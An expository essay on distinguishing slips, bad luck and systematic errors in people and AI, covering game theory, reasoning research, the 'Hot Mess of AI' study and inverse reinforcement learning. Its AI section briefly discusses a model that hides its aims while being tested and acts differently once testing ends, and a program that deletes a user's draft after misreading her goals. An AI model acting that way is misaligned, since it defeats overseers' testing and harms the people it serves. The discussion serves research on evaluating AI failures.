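The courier allowed for bad luck when he gave the bridge a 0.9 chance of getting him there, so a loss through bad luck is no evidence against him. But a wrong turn is evidence that he doesn't reliably do what he decides to do, and this affects what he should decide. Suppose the streets near the bridge are so confusing that he takes a wrong turn, and is late, on one trip in four, but he never gets lost on the ring road. His chance of getting there is now 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, by the bridge and 0.7 by the ring road. Each wrong turn is still an accident, but if he knows how often he makes them and keeps taking the bridge, his choice of the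 worse route is an avoidable failure.

The distinction between bad luck and a slip also depends on what we count as part of the agent. If the courier's satnav sends him down the wrong street, that is bad luck if we are judging him alone, but a slip if we are judging him and his satnav together.

### Selten's trembling hand

In game theory, slips help to explain which threats are worth believing. Suppose a newcomer is thinking of setting up next to the trader in the market square. She can respond by sharing the customers or by starting a price war. The first number in each pair is the newcomer's payoff and the second is hers:

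| | Trader would share | Trader would start a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays away | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Newcomer sets up | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. "Set up" and "share" form one. "Stay away" and "price war" form another, because the threat of a price war keeps the newcomer away, and the trader loses nothing by making it as long as she never has to carry it out. But if he did set up, she would get 0 from a price war and 1 from sharing, so he has no good reason to believe the threat.

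In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed excluding such equilibria by supposing that a player's hand may tremble, so that every action has some small probability of happening by mistake. Suppose the newcomer means to stay away but sets up by mistake with probability ε. The trader can then expect 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε if she plans to share, and 2(1 − ε) = 2 − 2ε if she plans a price war, so sharing is better however small ε is. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if each player's strategy remains a best reply to some pattern of trembles by the others as the trembles shrink to zero. The equilibrium with the threat fails this test. The other passes, because the newcomer can still expect 1 − 2ε from setting up if the trader starts a price war by mistake with probability ε.

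Selten's players can be arbitrarily close to perfectly rational, and they explain every unexpected move as a tremble. Selten also assumed that trembles at different points in a game are independent, so a player who has just trembled is no more likely than before to tremble again.

### When an unexpected move is not a slip

Ken Binmore objected that a player who has made one unexpected move may be reasoning differently and not slipping at all. His example was the Centipede, a game devised by the economist Robert Rosenthal, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. In a version with three turns, the payoffs might be these:

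| How the game ends | Rosa gets | Tom gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa takes the money at the first turn | £1 | £0 |
| Tom takes it at the second turn | £0 | £2 |
| Rosa takes it at the third turn | £3 | £1 |
| Nobody takes it | £2 | £4 |

At the third turn, Rosa would rather take £3 than pass and get £2. Tom can foresee this, so at the second turn he would take £2 rather than pass and get £1. Rosa can foresee that too, so she takes £1 at the start. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, leaves both players poorer than if they had reached the third turn.

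Suppose Rosa passes at the first turn. If her hand trembled, she will almost certainly take the money next time, so Tom should take his £2. But he may instead conclude that she doesn't reason as he assumed. If he thinks she will pass again with probability r, he can expect 4r + (1 − r), or 1 + 3r, from passing, which is more than £2 if r is above a third. And if Rosa thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Tom will respond by passing, she can expect more than £1 from passing and then taking the £3, so she had a good reason to pass and Tom would be wrong to call it a slip.

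Binmore concludes more broadly that we can judge how clever it is to take the £1 only by considering what would have happened if Rosa had passed. A theory that cannot describe what would happen after a pass therefore has no basis for calling it rational to take the money. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he noted that a move during a game may give the other players valuable information, and that one could easily name ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious case behind it.

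The objection is stronger in longer games. Suppose the Centipede has a hundred turns and Tom thinks Rosa passes by mistake 1% of the time. At the start, he thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that she is someone who always passes. The probability of five independent slips in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. So after her fifth pass, he should think she is about ten times as likely to be passing on purpose as by mistake.

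In the price war example, sharing is the trader's best response whether the newcomer set up by mistake or for some strange reason of his own, because he makes no further moves. Treating an unexpected move as a slip is safe when nothing else depends on why the player made it.

### Softmax choice

Selten's trembles can be as frequent for disastrous actions as for harmless ones. Many models of choice assume instead that people make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. The best-known is the *softmax rule*, which economists call the logit rule. It makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's utility:

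P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(alternative))

The sum runs over all the available actions, including the one in question. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how closely the agent's choices follow her utilities. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the rule gives these probabilities:

| β | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
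| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

For β = 2, the calculation is e² / (e² + 1), or 7.39 / 8.39. If the two actions were worth 1 and 0.9 instead, the probability of choosing the better one would be only 0.55, because choosing the worse one would lose only 0.1 in value.

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utilities. An agent with β = 2 and utilities of 1 and 0 chooses exactly like one with β = 1 and utilities of 2 and 0. We cannot tell from their choices whether an agent cares a lot and is careless, or cares less and is more careful. As with split states, the probabilities also depend on how we list the actions. If the worse action appears twice under different names, the probability of the better one falls from 0.88 to 0.79, although the agent's situation is the same.

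The softmax rule can describe an agent who never slips. If her utilities vary from day to day in a particular random way, and she always takes the action that is best on the day, her choices follow exactly this rule. A trader who usually brings soup but occasionally brings ice cream may be absent-minded, or she may have heard a weather forecast that the observer missed.

Since every action has some chance of occurring, no single choice can rule out that an agent is a softmax chooser with the utilities we gave her, though a long series of choices can. If she takes the worse of two actions 80 times out of 100, she does not fit the rule for any β, because even at β = 0 the chance of this is less than one in a billion. Then either her errors are not random or we are wrong about what she wants.

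Economists have defended the assumption of rationality in a similar way. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) cites an explanation in *The Economist* that rational people may make mistakes but do not keep making the same ones. On this view, errors cancel out across a market. The economist Richard Thaler replied that many of the errors researchers have observed are systematic and so do not cancel.

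### Cohen on competence and performance

In the 1970s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists reported one systematic error after another in how people reason. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. He relied on a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, the rules a speaker has mastered, and *performance*, what she actually says. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence although she knows the grammar perfectly well. Cohen thought the same was true of reasoning, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

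1. Any standard of good reasoning needs support, and this has to come from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound.
2. A theory of people's reasoning competence is a systematic account of those same intuitions.
3. The standard and the competence therefore match, so no experiment can show that the competence is faulty.
4. When people give a wrong answer, either something interfered with their performance or the experimenter has misjudged the answer.

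The argument's first step is its weakest. If most people still believed, after reflection, that a coin that had landed tails five times was due to land heads, it would follow that this was sound reasoning. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett preferred to rely on the considered judgments of experts. Kahneman complained that defenders of human rationality recognised only two kinds of error: "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

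### Stanovich and West's correlations

To get past this dispute, Stanovich and West looked at which people make the errors. They compared four explanations of the gap between people's answers and the standard ones that would not make anybody irrational:

- *Performance errors*, which are passing lapses of attention or memory.
- *Computational limits*, which are lasting limits on what a person's mind can do.
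- *The wrong norm*, when the experimenter judges the answers by an inappropriate standard.
- *A different understanding of the task*, when people correctly answer a question other than the one the experimenter meant to ask.

If all errors were random lapses, a person's score on one kind of problem would be almost useless for predicting her score on another. Suppose everyone reasons perfectly apart from random slips on one problem in five. Then one in five people will fail the second problem, whether they passed or failed the first.

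Stanovich and West gave students several reasoning tasks and compared their scores with one another and with their results on the Scholastic Assessment Test (SAT), a university entrance exam that served as a measure of cognitive ability. In one task, students judged whether a conclusion followed logically when its truth pointed the other way. In another, the psychologist Peter Wason's *selection task*, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the student has to pick those that could disprove the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but fewer than one person in ten usually gets this right. The correlations with SAT scores were as follows:

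| Task | About 180 students | About 530 students |
|---|---|---|
| Logic with misleading content | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Selection task | 0.39 | – |
| Using statistics instead of a vivid anecdote | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Evaluating arguments | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Judging whether two things are related | – | 0.24 |
| Testing one variable at a time | – | 0.22 |
| Not judging decisions by their results | – | 0.17 |
| Not being swayed by "if only" thoughts | – | 0.21 |
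| All seven tasks combined | – | 0.55 |

(The last three tasks measured biases, so Stanovich and West reported negative correlations. The table reverses the signs so that a higher number always means that abler students did better.)

Scores on the different tasks also correlated with each other, mostly between 0.25 and 0.40. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing the research, points out that statistical reasoning and argument evaluation were the one pair that did not correlate significantly in the study with four tasks. Stanovich and West concluded that random lapses account for only a small part of the gap.

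One could object that some people are more careless than others. Suppose half of the students slip on 10% of problems and half on 30%. Of those who fail one problem, 25% will fail the next, compared with 19% of those who pass it, even though every error is a slip. Stanovich and West's definitions cover this case, because they define performance errors as passing lapses and computational limits as anything that would recur in a repeat test. But this classification leaves open whether the low scorers reasoned badly or failed to concentrate.

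The correlations with SAT scores suggest that computational limits explain some of the errors, which would excuse those errors if the limits were beyond the students' control. But these limits are far from a complete explanation, since some students with below-average SAT scores gave the standard answers, and overconfidence was almost unrelated to ability. *What intelligence tests miss*, a later summary from the British Psychological Society, reports correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on many such tasks, low enough that many intelligent people could still reason badly.

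To check whether psychologists were using the wrong norm, Stanovich and West borrowed a principle from Slovic and Tversky, that people who understand a sound rule better should be more likely to accept it. Most of the standard norms did well by this criterion, because more able students tended to follow them. An exception was a question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects the disease, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If someone chosen at random tests positive, the probability that they have the disease is just under 2%, but students who put it above 90% had higher cognitive ability than those who put it below 10%. It seems more likely that Slovic and Tversky's principle is unreliable than that the standard rule is wrong for such problems, as some critics claim, since anyone can check the 2% by counting the cases in a large population.

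Stanovich and West's best-known test of whether people understand a task differently used Linda, an imaginary woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 150 students, 121 thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics defend these students by suggesting that they read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". But the 121 students' average SAT score was 82 points lower than that of the 29 who avoided the error, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Stanovich and West take this as support for the psychologists' reading of the question. It gives some support, but high SAT scores may partly reflect a talent for guessing what an examiner wants.

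### Three tests for an accident

These arguments suggest three ways to check whether a set of failures was accidental.

(a) *The errors scatter around the goal.* Suppose the trader means to pour 300 ml of soup into every bowl. One day she pours 290, 310, 305 and 295 ml, which averages 300. Her hand was unsteady. Another day she pours 280, 285, 275 and 280 ml, which averages 280. Something made her pour too little each time, such as a small ladle or a wish to save soup.

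(b) *The errors do not correlate across tasks.* If she also gives too little bread and too little change, lapses of attention are a poor explanation.

(c) *The errors average out over repetitions.* A hundred bowls poured as on the first day would use very nearly 30 litres of soup, but a hundred poured as on the second day would use about 28.

Statisticians combine (a) and (c) by splitting the average squared error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance from the average result to the goal, and *variance* is the average squared distance of the results from their own average:

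error = bias² + variance

On the first day, the bias is 0 and the variance is 62.5, so all of the error is variance. On the second day, the bias is 20 ml and the variance is 12.5, so the error is 20² + 12.5 = 412.5, and variance accounts for only about 3% of it.

None of these tests is conclusive. Slips cannot scatter evenly around a goal that nobody can exceed. For example, a student who knows every answer can only lose marks through a careless mistake. A systematic error can be excusable if the agent had no way to discover it, or it may show that she has a different goal.

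Random errors can still do harm, even when they average out. If one patient gets double the right dose of a medicine and another gets none, the average dose is correct, but both patients suffer. Someone who makes such slips and takes no precautions is like the courier who gets lost near the bridge and keeps going that way.

### Systematic and incoherent errors in AI systems

A language model can answer the same question thirty times without remembering its earlier answers, whereas a person would remember them. This makes it much easier to separate bias from variance in a model's errors than in a person's. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compared repeated answers to find out whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing (bias) or by doing something different each time (variance).

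The title comes from an earlier essay by one of the team. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that a familiar fear about AI, in which a machine covers the Earth with paperclip factories, assumes that a very intelligent system would also be extremely consistent. Humans are intelligent, but he described them as a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by how well their behaviour fits a single set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent by the first group tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. The survey measured only people's impressions, and its sample was very small.

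Hägele and colleagues measure *error-incoherence*, which is variance divided by total error. It was 100% on the trader's first day and 3% on her second. One of their benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real software problems, and unit tests check whether each solution works. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the goal is always 1. If a model passes a test in a proportion p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore simply p:

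| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model tries again after a failed run, it has an 80% chance of passing in the first row, but trying again does not help in the last row.

The team also used multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and safety questions, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, with at least 30 runs per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they usually did three runs with each of ten sets of example questions, so some of the variation came from the examples rather than chance.

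On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short runs on the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent. This is good evidence that length is associated with incoherence even when difficulty is constant, though it does not show that longer reasoning causes it. On many questions, a long argument may be able to make more wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

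Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But the variation came from 4,096 different starting points. Because the models always chose the most probable next symbol, a model given the same starting point would repeat its error exactly, so these errors aren't slips in the courier's sense.

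Averaging had the effect expected under test (c). The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 answers left about 3% of the variance of a single answer, while bias stayed the same. Any set of independent answers would behave like this. However, a system acting in the world often cannot take an action 32 times and use the average. The study did not check whether a model that fails one task also tends to fail others, as test (b) requires.

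Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They also warn that developers can train a system to reliably pursue a badly chosen goal. They could not learn much about this risk from their own tasks, which had clear right answers.

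### How much the AI results support

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the result about length but objects to most of the rest. It argues that the paper exaggerated the effect of model size, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. Members of the paper's team replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but they revised their summary, which now calls the relationship inconsistent. They also admitted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and one of them suggested the clumsier but more accurate "cross-sample error-consistency".

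The essay also points out that a model with hardly any errors can still have a very high error-incoherence, and that a broken model which always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. Both follow from the definition, which concerns what errors are like, not how many there are. A more serious objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. In the table of passes, a test that a model never passes counts as pure bias whether the model has a different goal or can't write the code, even if it fails in thirty different ways. A low error-incoherence is therefore poor evidence of a wrong goal, though a high one is fairly good evidence that many failures are accidental.

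Making a test harder can lower a model's error-incoherence. If the model's pass rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, its error triples but its error-incoherence halves. The main result could therefore have gone the other way, which suggests that one commenter was wrong to call it trivial on the grounds that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

Another commenter noted that variation is sometimes the best policy. Anyone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat, so a good player's unpredictable moves are not slips. A model that writes a different poem each time someone asks for one hasn't slipped either. Variation is evidence of an accident only if the agent was trying to do the same thing every time.

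A model might also conceal its aims while people are testing it. The team replies that such a model's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently achieve something its developers did not want. That is right about failures during the tests, but a model that waited until the tests were over would show no bias in them.

Even real incoherence may have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong essay, distinguishes a model that loses track of an instruction over a long task, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has everything it needs but weighs it wrongly. The first resembles a slip. The second is like the case of the courier with the unread closure notice, so it may be avoidable. The third may be a systematic fault in the model's values. The essay proposes two experiments, one that repeats the instruction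 just before the model acts and one that gives the model an explicit chance to ask for more information. Its author expects these changes to prevent most failures, and expects lost instructions to be the most common cause in long tasks, but has not yet run either experiment.

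## Telling an error from a goal

When the trader kept pouring about 280 ml of soup instead of 300, she may have been failing to pour 300 because her ladle was small, or succeeding at saving soup. Before we can call anything a slip, bad luck or the effect of a limit, we need to know what the agent was trying to do. We usually work that out by watching her and assuming she is fairly good at getting what she wants. So we need her goal to identify her errors, but we inferred that goal by assuming she makes few of them.

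Economists who use Paul Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference* break this circle by assuming that people choose rationally and inferring their preferences from their choices. This assumption is often accurate enough for studying shoppers, but taken strictly it rules out error and implies that the courier who turned into the wrong street wanted to be there.

### Charity and the intentional stance

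Some philosophers think we cannot interpret anyone without an assumption of this kind. Suppose a traveller hears islanders use a word whenever it rains. He translates it as "rain" because he assumes they can usually tell when it is raining. If they might always be wrong about the weather, the word could just as well mean "sunshine". Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that people are mostly right and consistent, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Someone who seemed wrong about nearly everything would give us no reason to think she had beliefs at all.

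Daniel Dennett defended a similar assumption on the grounds that it is useful. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still predict that it will move its queen out of danger. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires.

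Aronowitz notes in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that, on such views, we prefer interpretations that make sense of what people do, but other evidence can override that preference. She suggests that we could study people as we study volcanoes, but then there might be no science of the mind.

These are good reasons to assume that an agent is mostly rational. They are less help in judging a particular failure, because they don't determine which of her actions are irrational.

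### Tea 88% of the time

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time, and we explain this with the softmax rule, under which she makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. If tea is better for her by d, the rule gives

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | d | β | β × d | P(tea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and is fairly careful | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
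| She likes tea more and is less careful | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| She likes coffee and usually picks the worse drink | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0.88 |

As before, we can learn only the product of the two numbers from her choices, however many cups we watch her drink. Under the first two explanations, her mistakes are the times she chooses coffee, but under the third they are the times she chooses tea, so a friend who wanted to please her should bring coffee.

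A negative β can describe realistic behaviour, even though the rule normally requires β to be zero or more. For example, a coffee lover abroad who had learned the local words for "tea" and "coffee" the wrong way round would behave like this. Under the principle of charity, we consider that explanation only if something else supports it, such as a puzzled look when her cup arrives. The principle doesn't help us choose between the first two explanations.

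### Three explanations that fit everything

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behaviour by pairing a *reward function* with a *planner*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner is the procedure, possibly faulty, that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits if the planner turns that reward function into the policy the person actually follows.

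Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. Most people would conclude that she wanted to submit on time and underestimated the work. But three other pairs fit everything she does:

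| Planner | Reward function | How well she does |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Never fails |
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Never fails, because nothing matters to her |
| Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Fails completely at every step |

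Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows her whole policy, so more observation can't help. Asking her can't help either, because her policy includes her answers, and the perverse planner would produce the same ones.

The result also affects anyone who wants to help her. Whatever the helper does, her behaviour fits some goal under which the helper's regret would be at least half the worst possible.

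### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The three pairs look contrived, and the obvious reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity) and show that the reply fails:

1. Any pair that fits contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So a program for the policy need only be slightly longer than a program for the pair.
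2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three contrived pairs.
3. Each contrived pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.

If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and these conversions add at most 100, each contrived pair takes no more than 10,100.

This argument doesn't show that the intended pair is longer, since it could itself be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it must be much longer. One of their reasons is that the intended planner has to include every human bias in exact amounts. For example, in one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another of their reasons is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, so the policy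 alone cannot determine them.

The second reason is good evidence that people disagree, but weaker evidence about program length. If "wants to finish, and underestimates how long things take" is the shortest way to describe thousands of the student's actions, the intended pair may be about as simple as the contrived ones.

Their other result does not depend on the conjecture. It reverses the sign of every reward in the intended pair and has the planner reverse the signs back before it starts. The new pair fits equally well and is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot clearly distinguish a student who wants to submit on time from one who wants to miss the deadline and is systematically bad at missing deadlines. A few bits could still matter, because each extra bit halves an explanation's weight under a universal prior, but which explanation needs them depends on the programming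 language.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can perform these conversions. In an unreasonable language, the symbol "0" could stand for the intended pair, and every other pair could take millions of bits. That language would give the right answer only because its designer already knew it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors raised the same problem of deciding which machines are natural. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not single out the intended pair either, because the indifferent planner can run about as fast as the policy.

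### What people already know about one another

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. For example, most would agree that a man who snatches his hand from a hot stove did not want to burn it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

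This ordinary background knowledge rules out the three contrived pairs, but it is less decisive in the cases where a verdict matters. Almost everybody would agree about the student. They would agree less about a smoker who says she wants to stop and then buys another packet. She may be failing at her goal, or she may prefer smoking and say she wants to stop to please her doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's view that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. Somebody has to supply a normative assumption in addition to the facts, even when nearly everyone would supply the same one.

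### One formula, two agents

People who agree about all this can still disagree about which part of the agent counts as her goal. Aronowitz imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When the diner notices that the menu has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she is drawn to the Xi'an noodles instead of the eggplant. Psychologists have documented many such reversals, which seem to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

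Aronowitz adapts two models from the literature so that they use the same mathematics and produce the same choices:

- In the *structural model*, the diner has stable and consistent preferences but gets only noisy glimpses of them. Seeing that one noodle dish is much better than a similar one gives her a clue that it must be good. She makes the best choice she can on the clues she has.
- In the *dispositional model*, no stable preferences lie behind the glimpses. Her preferences are her tendencies to have such glimpses. Aronowitz compares this to a board of pegs through which balls fall and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the board represents the curve.

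Suppose she orders the noodles. On the structural model, she may have preferred eggplant all along and ordered the wrong dish because she could not see her preferences clearly. That looks like an unavoidable failure. On the dispositional model, she ordered what she preferred, but her preferences do not meet the usual standard of consistency.

A theory of *approximate rationality* describes how real people come close to the ideal, and Aronowitz expects nearly every such theory to have a rival of this kind. She considers three ways to choose between a theory and its rival. Ideal decision theory doesn't help, because its arguments concern what agents do and don't require any particular internal structure. A Dutch book, for example, works against anyone who would accept the bets, however she arrived at her prices. Brain scans might count against the dispositional model if they revealed a tidy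 ranking of dishes, but there is no agreed criterion for what in a brain would count as a preference. Simplicity favours the structural model for very consistent people and the dispositional model for very erratic ones, and most people are somewhere in between.

One could instead choose the model that describes people as more rational, as charity suggests. Aronowitz objects that the two models describe people as rational in different ways that can't be compared on a common scale. She adds that researchers who want to find out whether people are rational can't favour a theory because it describes them as rational. This seems right. We may need charity to find any goals at all, but we can't then treat the resulting low rate of error as a discovery.

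### Learning a person's errors

Computer scientists meet the same problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the person chooses perfectly or follows the softmax rule. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how a wrong assumption can lead a program to misread the student. If the program explains her late nights by a preference for immediate pleasures, it may infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

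They tried to learn the planner from data instead. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: either we know the goals in some tasks, or the person is close to perfect. They tested the methods on simulated agents moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident, and half of the agents also made random errors. The score is the reward someone could earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum:

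| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume softmax choice | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and goals together, with no such start | 3% |

In the last row, the method inferred almost nothing about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their actions better than the method that started from a perfect planner. With perfect planners on new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64%. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has separated goals from errors correctly.

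The successful methods needed a lot of information. In the third row, the program was given the goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. Learning the planner also lowered the score, because the program could only approximate it. With perfect planners, an exact planning method scored 98%, while the learned planners stayed below 90%. The agents were all simulated, and the researchers had chosen their true goals.

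A known error can reveal a goal that perfectly rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice near a dangerous hole, where a rational person moves away whatever she wants most. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can see which reward she prefers. This works only because the observer has learned about her optimism in some other way.

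### When the model of error is slightly wrong

An observer's model of someone's errors will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake distorts the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that if people follow the softmax rule and the observer has the wrong positive value of β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. For the tea drinker, the first two explanations therefore lead to the same advice. But an observer who assumes perfect choice has no such protection if that assumption is even slightly wrong.

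The *discount factor*, which sets how much less a person cares about later rewards, is more troublesome. Suppose a club pays a member £90 on the day she joins, charges £10 on every later day she stays, and charges £100 on the day she leaves. If she values each day's money at 0.9 times the previous day's, the payments total zero for her, however long she stays. Leaving the next day, for example, gives 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. So these payments do not affect her behaviour, even if they are a thousand times larger. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result for a form of softmax choice: even when we know the planner exactly, behaviour determines the reward function except for payments that cancel out like these.

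Suppose her true discount factor is 0.91. Joining for life is then worth 90 − 10 × 0.91/0.09, or about −£11. An observer who assumes 0.9 could multiply the payments by a thousand and add them to her goals without changing any of his predictions. With the true factor, however, those payments would be worth about −£11,000 and could outweigh everything else she wants.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to a similar ranking of policies, though in 2022 they had expected it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. For a wide class of models, any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of 0.5, which they consider very large. The same holds for mistakes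 about the outcomes of actions.

Slightly inaccurate observations of behaviour can be just as harmful. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.5% of the time, the softmax rule implies that she prefers tea, but at 49.5% it implies that she prefers coffee. An observer could easily mistake one rate for the other.

These are worst cases, and real goals may rarely contain anything like the club's payments. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that restricting the possible goals might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true goal is still among them. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and others in which a wrong model caused large errors, but improving the model reduced them. So a better model of people's errors is worth having, although it isn't guaranteed to help.

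### Where recent methods put the error

Newer methods differ in which errors they allow for. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who go over patches of ice. An observer can explain this by assuming either that they failed to notice the ice, or that they noticed everything and value driving on ice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs. Observers can only partly infer an agent's beliefs about the world from her behaviour, so even if they have seen everything she does, they may be unable to predict what she will do when circumstances change.

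The fault can also lie in the observer's records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decision may look poor because the patient's file leaves out something the doctor saw. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions appear optimal. If adding one symptom to the file would justify a treatment, the doctor probably saw that symptom, but if the file would have to describe a different patient, a mistake is more likely.

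*Declared bounds* on error are another way to limit the excuses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a set of possible reward functions from people who choose imperfectly, given a limit on how imperfect they are. Suppose we declare that the tea drinker loses at most 0.2 units of utility per cup, on average, through her mistakes. If tea is better by d, she loses 0.12d on average, so d can be at most 1.67. If coffee is better by d, she loses 0.88d, so d can be at most 0.23. The bound allows a weak preference for coffee but excludes a strong one. These limits depend on the figure of 0.2, which we can't infer from her choices.

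Developers face a similar choice when they train language models on people's ratings of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β for each piece of feedback. It objects to methods that give less weight to every response in situations where people tend to be biased, since some people avoid the bias. This refinement is sensible, but somebody must still decide which responses show bias and which show what people want.

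### Whether any failure can be excused

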